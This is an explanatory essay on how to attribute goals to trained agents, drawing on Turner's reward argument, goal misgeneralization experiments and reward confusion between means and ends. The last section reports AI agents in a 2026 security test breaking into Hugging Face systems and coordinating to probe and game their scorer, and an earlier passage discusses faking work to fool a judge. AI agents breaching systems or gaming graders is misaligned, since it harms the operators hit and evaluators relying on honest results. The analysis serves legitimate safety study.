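Suppose someone says that the corridor agent wants to reach G. If goals belong to the designer's description, the claim means that training rewarded entering G. An observer can then predict that the agent will eventually learn to go left if the engineer moves the exit to the left of A and resumes training, but not where the agent will go once training is over. If the agent encodes its goal, some state inside it stands for reaching G or for the reward that follows, and changing that state should change the agent's route. If goals are patterns in behaviour, the claim means that assuming the agent seeks G predicts its moves better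 than a simple rule does, and an observer can expect this to hold in places similar to those already tested.

| View | What "it wants G" means | A prediction this supports | A prediction this doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's description | Training rewarded entering G | With more training, the agent will follow the reward to a new place | Where the agent goes after training ends |
| Encoded by the agent | An internal state represents G as good, and the agent chooses by it | Overwriting that state changes the route | That the agent finds G where it can't recognize it |
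| Pattern in behaviour | Seeking G predicts its moves better than a rule does | It will head for G in similar mazes | What editing one activation will do |

Everyone expects the agent to take three steps to the right in the original corridor, but they disagree about what happens when the exit moves, someone edits the agent or training resumes.

### Whether trained agents want reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues against the common assumption that a reinforcement-learning agent wants reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward.

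In one of his examples, a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever the agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processing that led to the action. That processing dealt with rubbish, for example by recognizing it and guiding the agent to pick it up, so the agent becomes more inclined to find rubbish and bin it. None of the processing dealt with the button, so training has not given the agent a desire to have the button pressed. If the agent cares about rubbish and later learns how the button works, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would make it more likely to press the button again and less likely to deal with rubbish.

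Turner argues that training doesn't have to produce agents that want reward just because it favours agents that get a lot of it. By the same reasoning, training should also produce agents that want whatever coincides with reward. If an agent gets a reward only at a certain goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as getting reward. Similarly, evolution favoured animals that left many descendants, but it didn't produce animals whose main aim is to have as many as possible.

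Turner also claims that reward changes the agent's processing and doesn't express how good an outcome is. He thinks designers should choose rewards for their effect on that processing. Reward shaping fits this description, because engineers needn't care about the intermediate steps they reward.

Turner denies that the agent adopts the reward as its goal, but he doesn't deny that it has goals. The agent in the example aims to put rubbish away. His argument therefore doesn't support the view that goals exist only in the designer's description. If he is right, people can't infer a trained agent's goals from its reward function and have to study its behaviour or its internal workings.

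What the agent comes to prefer depends on what it tries. Suppose again that a button in A, in the corridor, sends a reward of 10 and leaves the agent where it is. A Q-learner that has already learned to go right, and always takes the action with the highest entry, will never press it. If the agent sometimes acts at random, it will eventually press the button. With a full correction, the entry for pressing then rises above 10, and the agent prefers the button to G from then on. Mathematical guarantees that a learner will find the policy with the most reward generally assume that it keeps trying everything. Turner points out that a real agent can't, since some actions would destroy it.

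Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that a policy of doing whatever brings reward will tend to earn more than one of doing the task, so training should come to favour the reward-seeking policy. For example, suppose each job the judge approves earns a reward of 1, and one job in twenty is impossible but can be faked well enough to fool the judge. An agent that only does the task earns an average of 0.95 per job, while one that aims for the judge's approval earns 1.

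Byrnes suggested how training might not have this effect. Early on, completing the task and getting the reward go together, so the agent might come to want either. If it comes to want the task done, and understands its own training well enough, it can avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Christiano thought this plausible only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice.

Turner's argument is therefore more convincing for a rare source of reward, such as a hidden button, than for frequent errors in judging the agent's work. An agent can avoid one button more easily than it can avoid errors that affect one job in twenty. Even so, frequent errors might teach it only to fake certain kinds of job, not to want approval in general.

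Some agents aim at reward because their designers built them to. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Turner accepts that AIXI and other planners with a built-in aim are exceptions, though he doesn't expect advanced AI to come from such designs. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE. Richard Ngo, another commenter, recommended distinguishing what the learning algorithm optimizes from what the learned policy optimizes. The algorithm can optimize reward even if the policy it produces does not.

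### Choosing by predicted outcomes

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines when a policy has goals of its own. A policy plans towards internally represented goals if it has some favoured set of outcomes (its goals) and consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to those outcomes.

Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent from 2018 with three learned models. One estimates the current state from what the agent has observed, another predicts the state that follows an action, and a third predicts the reward in each state. Before acting, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and refines its plan towards the sequences with the highest totals. If the reward model has learned to predict high reward for certain outcomes, those outcomes count as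 goals.

PlaNet comes close to being an agent that wants reward, but it maximizes the output of its reward model, which can be wrong. Suppose such an agent learns in the corridor that reward comes from the red tile in G. If the engineer then moves the tile to A but leaves the reward in G, the agent will plan a route to A. Ngo and colleagues point out that making such an agent better at predicting where its actions lead could make matters worse, because it would pursue the wrong outcome more competently.

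The definition distinguishes between the two noughts-and-crosses players, even though they make identical moves. The minimax player has an internally represented goal because it chooses each move by predicting whether it leads to a win. The lookup table has no such goal because it predicts nothing. A Q-table falls in between, because it predicts reward but not outcomes. Its entries don't distinguish reaching G from any other event that would bring the same reward equally soon, so strictly speaking the Q-learner encodes value but has no goal in this sense.

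However, the definition doesn't distinguish ends from means. Ngo and colleagues mention that AlphaZero learned human chess concepts such as king safety. AlphaZero tends to favour outcomes in which its king is safe, so king safety seems to count as a goal, though it matters only because it helps AlphaZero win.

In 2022, Ngo and colleagues called it an open question how far networks without separate models implicitly plan towards goals. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied in 2025 formed plans and acted on them, which is good evidence that at least one such network does something like this. The maze network provides weaker evidence. It encoded the location of a target, but the experiments didn't show that it predicted where its moves would lead.

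### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, where it had to get past enemies and obstacles and earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. When they placed the coin at random in new levels, the agent generally ignored it and kept heading to the right, still avoiding the obstacles on its way to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills but appeared to use them for a different goal.

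The number of coins such an agent collects can be misleading, because a randomly placed coin is often on its path. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference might only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

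Someone who thinks a goal is only the designer's description of the agent can say that the agent's goal was the coin, because the program rewarded it for reaching the coin. This explains why the researchers counted the test runs as failures, but it wrongly predicts where the agent will go.

On the pattern view, the agent's goal was to get to the right. Langosco and colleagues build this view into their definition, which uses Orseau and colleagues' test of whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a rule does. They also considered whether the agent was looking for the tall wall that stood next to the coin in training, but further experiments favoured "move right". The agent had to get past different obstacles in each level and still ended up at the right, which supports calling this a goal even though it is so simple that it might seem to be a rule.

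Behaviour alone can't show whether the agent encoded this goal, but the experiment did provide some evidence about the agent's parts. Langosco and colleagues found that its actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor had learned a direction, whereas the critic had learned to value a location. The answer to "What does this agent value?" therefore depends on which part is meant. A critic of this kind affects the actor only through training, so someone who inferred its goal from the critic might have mispredicted the agent's moves.

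Sometimes even the designer's reward does not determine which goal is right in a new situation. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to pursue colour or shape, and the reward in training did not distinguish between the two.

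### High value and terminal goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent that earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The extra keys earned it nothing, and the delay reduced its discounted return.

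This agent may have come to want keys for their own sake, or it may have wanted to open chests and overestimated how many keys it needed. One way to find out would be to put it in a level that visibly has no chests. An agent that collects keys only to open chests would have no reason to pick them up there.

A high value estimate is ambiguous in the same way. The corridor's table rates going right from B at 0.9, but all of that value comes from G, and arriving in B earns nothing. The agent leaves B on the next step, so a researcher who found the 0.9 inside a network and concluded that the agent wanted to be in B would wrongly expect it to stay. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a chess player who cares about protecting the queen only to the extent that it helps to win.

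Designers can make the same mistake when they choose a reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward function pays for states because they have high value. Apart from rescaling and adding a constant, such a reward has the form

r̂ = (1 − β) r + βV*,

where r is the reward the designer really cares about, V* is the value of a state under the best policy, and β, which is more than 0 and at most 1, is the degree to which r̂ confuses the two.

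In the corridor, even a β of 0.1 is too much. Suppose that the agent gets the mixed reward whenever it arrives in a cell. Entering G now pays 0.9, entering C pays 0.1 and entering B pays 0.09. From C, the agent can go right, collect 0.9 and end the episode. Or it can go back and forth between B and C forever, which brings

0.09 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9² × 0.09 + … ≈ 0.95.

This is more than 0.9, so the best policy under the mixed reward never enters G.

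Marklund and colleagues give an example of an endless task with three states. The agent earns 0 in the common state, −1 in a state that is only a means, and a large reward M in the state that is the real goal. Each time it tries to leave the common state, it has a small probability ε of reaching the means. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which sends it back to the common state. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer, knowing that the means leads to the goal, rewards it with 5 instead of −1. Staying there then earns 5 per step, while the cycle earns about 1.03. The agent stays, and by the true reward it earns −1 per step, the lowest average possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this example, any fixed degree of confusion between means and goal leads to the same result if M is large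 enough and ε is small enough.

The harm depends on the environment. In both examples, the agent can't reach the real goal often, but it can stay near a valuable intermediate state indefinitely. Potential-based shaping with the same values avoids the harm because it also penalizes the agent for leaving a valuable state.

An algorithm that learns the reward from people's choices can also confuse reward with value. Suppose someone compares two short clips that start in B, one ending in C and the other in A. Neither clip contains reward, but a person who wants the agent to get out will choose the one ending in C. The usual method assumes that people judge a clip only by the reward in it, so it infers that C itself is rewarding. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of this kind linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant.

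They think this explains a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to get to a key. An agent trained on a reward function learned from people's choices climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The top rung was a means to the key for those people, but the reward function made it worth reaching in itself for the agent.

An agent's design determines whether its internal states can show this difference. In the corridor's table, the entry of 1 for going right from C reflects an immediate reward and the entry of 0.9 for B reflects a later one, but nothing in the table marks which is which. An agent like PlaNet predicts rewards separately from where actions lead, so a researcher could check whether its reward model predicts any reward for arriving in B. A frozen policy made of three probabilities stores neither values nor rewards, so it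 may contain no fact about whether C is an end or a means.

### What "motivated" means in a recent investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers from the AI evaluation organization METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research examined the agents' written reasoning. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that decided whether an agent had passed.

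To find the agents' reasons, the investigators had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The model could give each agent several labels.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
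| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two counts are too close to show which motive mattered more. The word "primarily" depends on a further step, in which the model assigned each agent one main motive. This was understanding or getting access to the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues say that these two motives were often hard to separate and that they had no time to check the labels carefully. They also found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack.

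On the pattern view, a mistake the agents made is better evidence than the labels. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had obtained the answer in a forbidden way. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the scorer did neither, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting answers they had already worked out. An observer who knew how the scorer worked, and assumed only that the agents wanted a high score, would have expected them to submit those answers and stop. Their interest in the scorer makes sense once the observer takes their false belief into account. This is how the intentional stance is supposed to work, because the observer uses the goal and the belief together to predict behaviour that couldn't be predicted from the goal alone.

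But some agents may just have joined in with the others. A quarter of those in the table had an assignment or a share in a division of labour, and an OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. To test the two explanations, an experimenter could show the agents the scorer's code at the start. Agents that wanted to understand the scorer should then stop looking for information about it, while agents that were mainly following one another should continue as long as the others did.

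The view that agents encode their goals requires evidence about what produced the behaviour. An agent's written reasoning is relevant because it becomes part of the model's input, so a sentence about the scorer can affect what the agent does next. It isn't conclusive, because models can give reasons that leave out the real cause. Ngo and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which the correct answer to earlier questions was always "A". Language models then wrongly chose "A" and gave plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. A more direct test would be to replace an agent's sentences about a strict scorer with sentences saying that the scorer checks only the answer, and see whether its next actions change.

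The designer's description is least useful in this case. The agents had instructions to use one particular method and a warning that they would fail if they used any other, so the intended task doesn't explain their interest in the scorer. Their training might explain it, but the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the main model.

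Even if the agents were motivated to understand the scorer, this was probably a means to something else, most obviously a passing score. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others, which seems to show that they also wanted to help. This evidence is weaker because some of them already expected the scorer to disqualify them, and one reasoned that it had almost nothing left to lose.

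The case doesn't settle whether these agents were reward optimizers in Turner's sense. Many had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, so they couldn't choose between completing the task and getting a pass. A test would need a task the agent can complete and a scorer that the agent knows will fail the correct solution and pass a fake. An agent that wants the task done would submit the correct solution, while one that wants the score would submit the fake.
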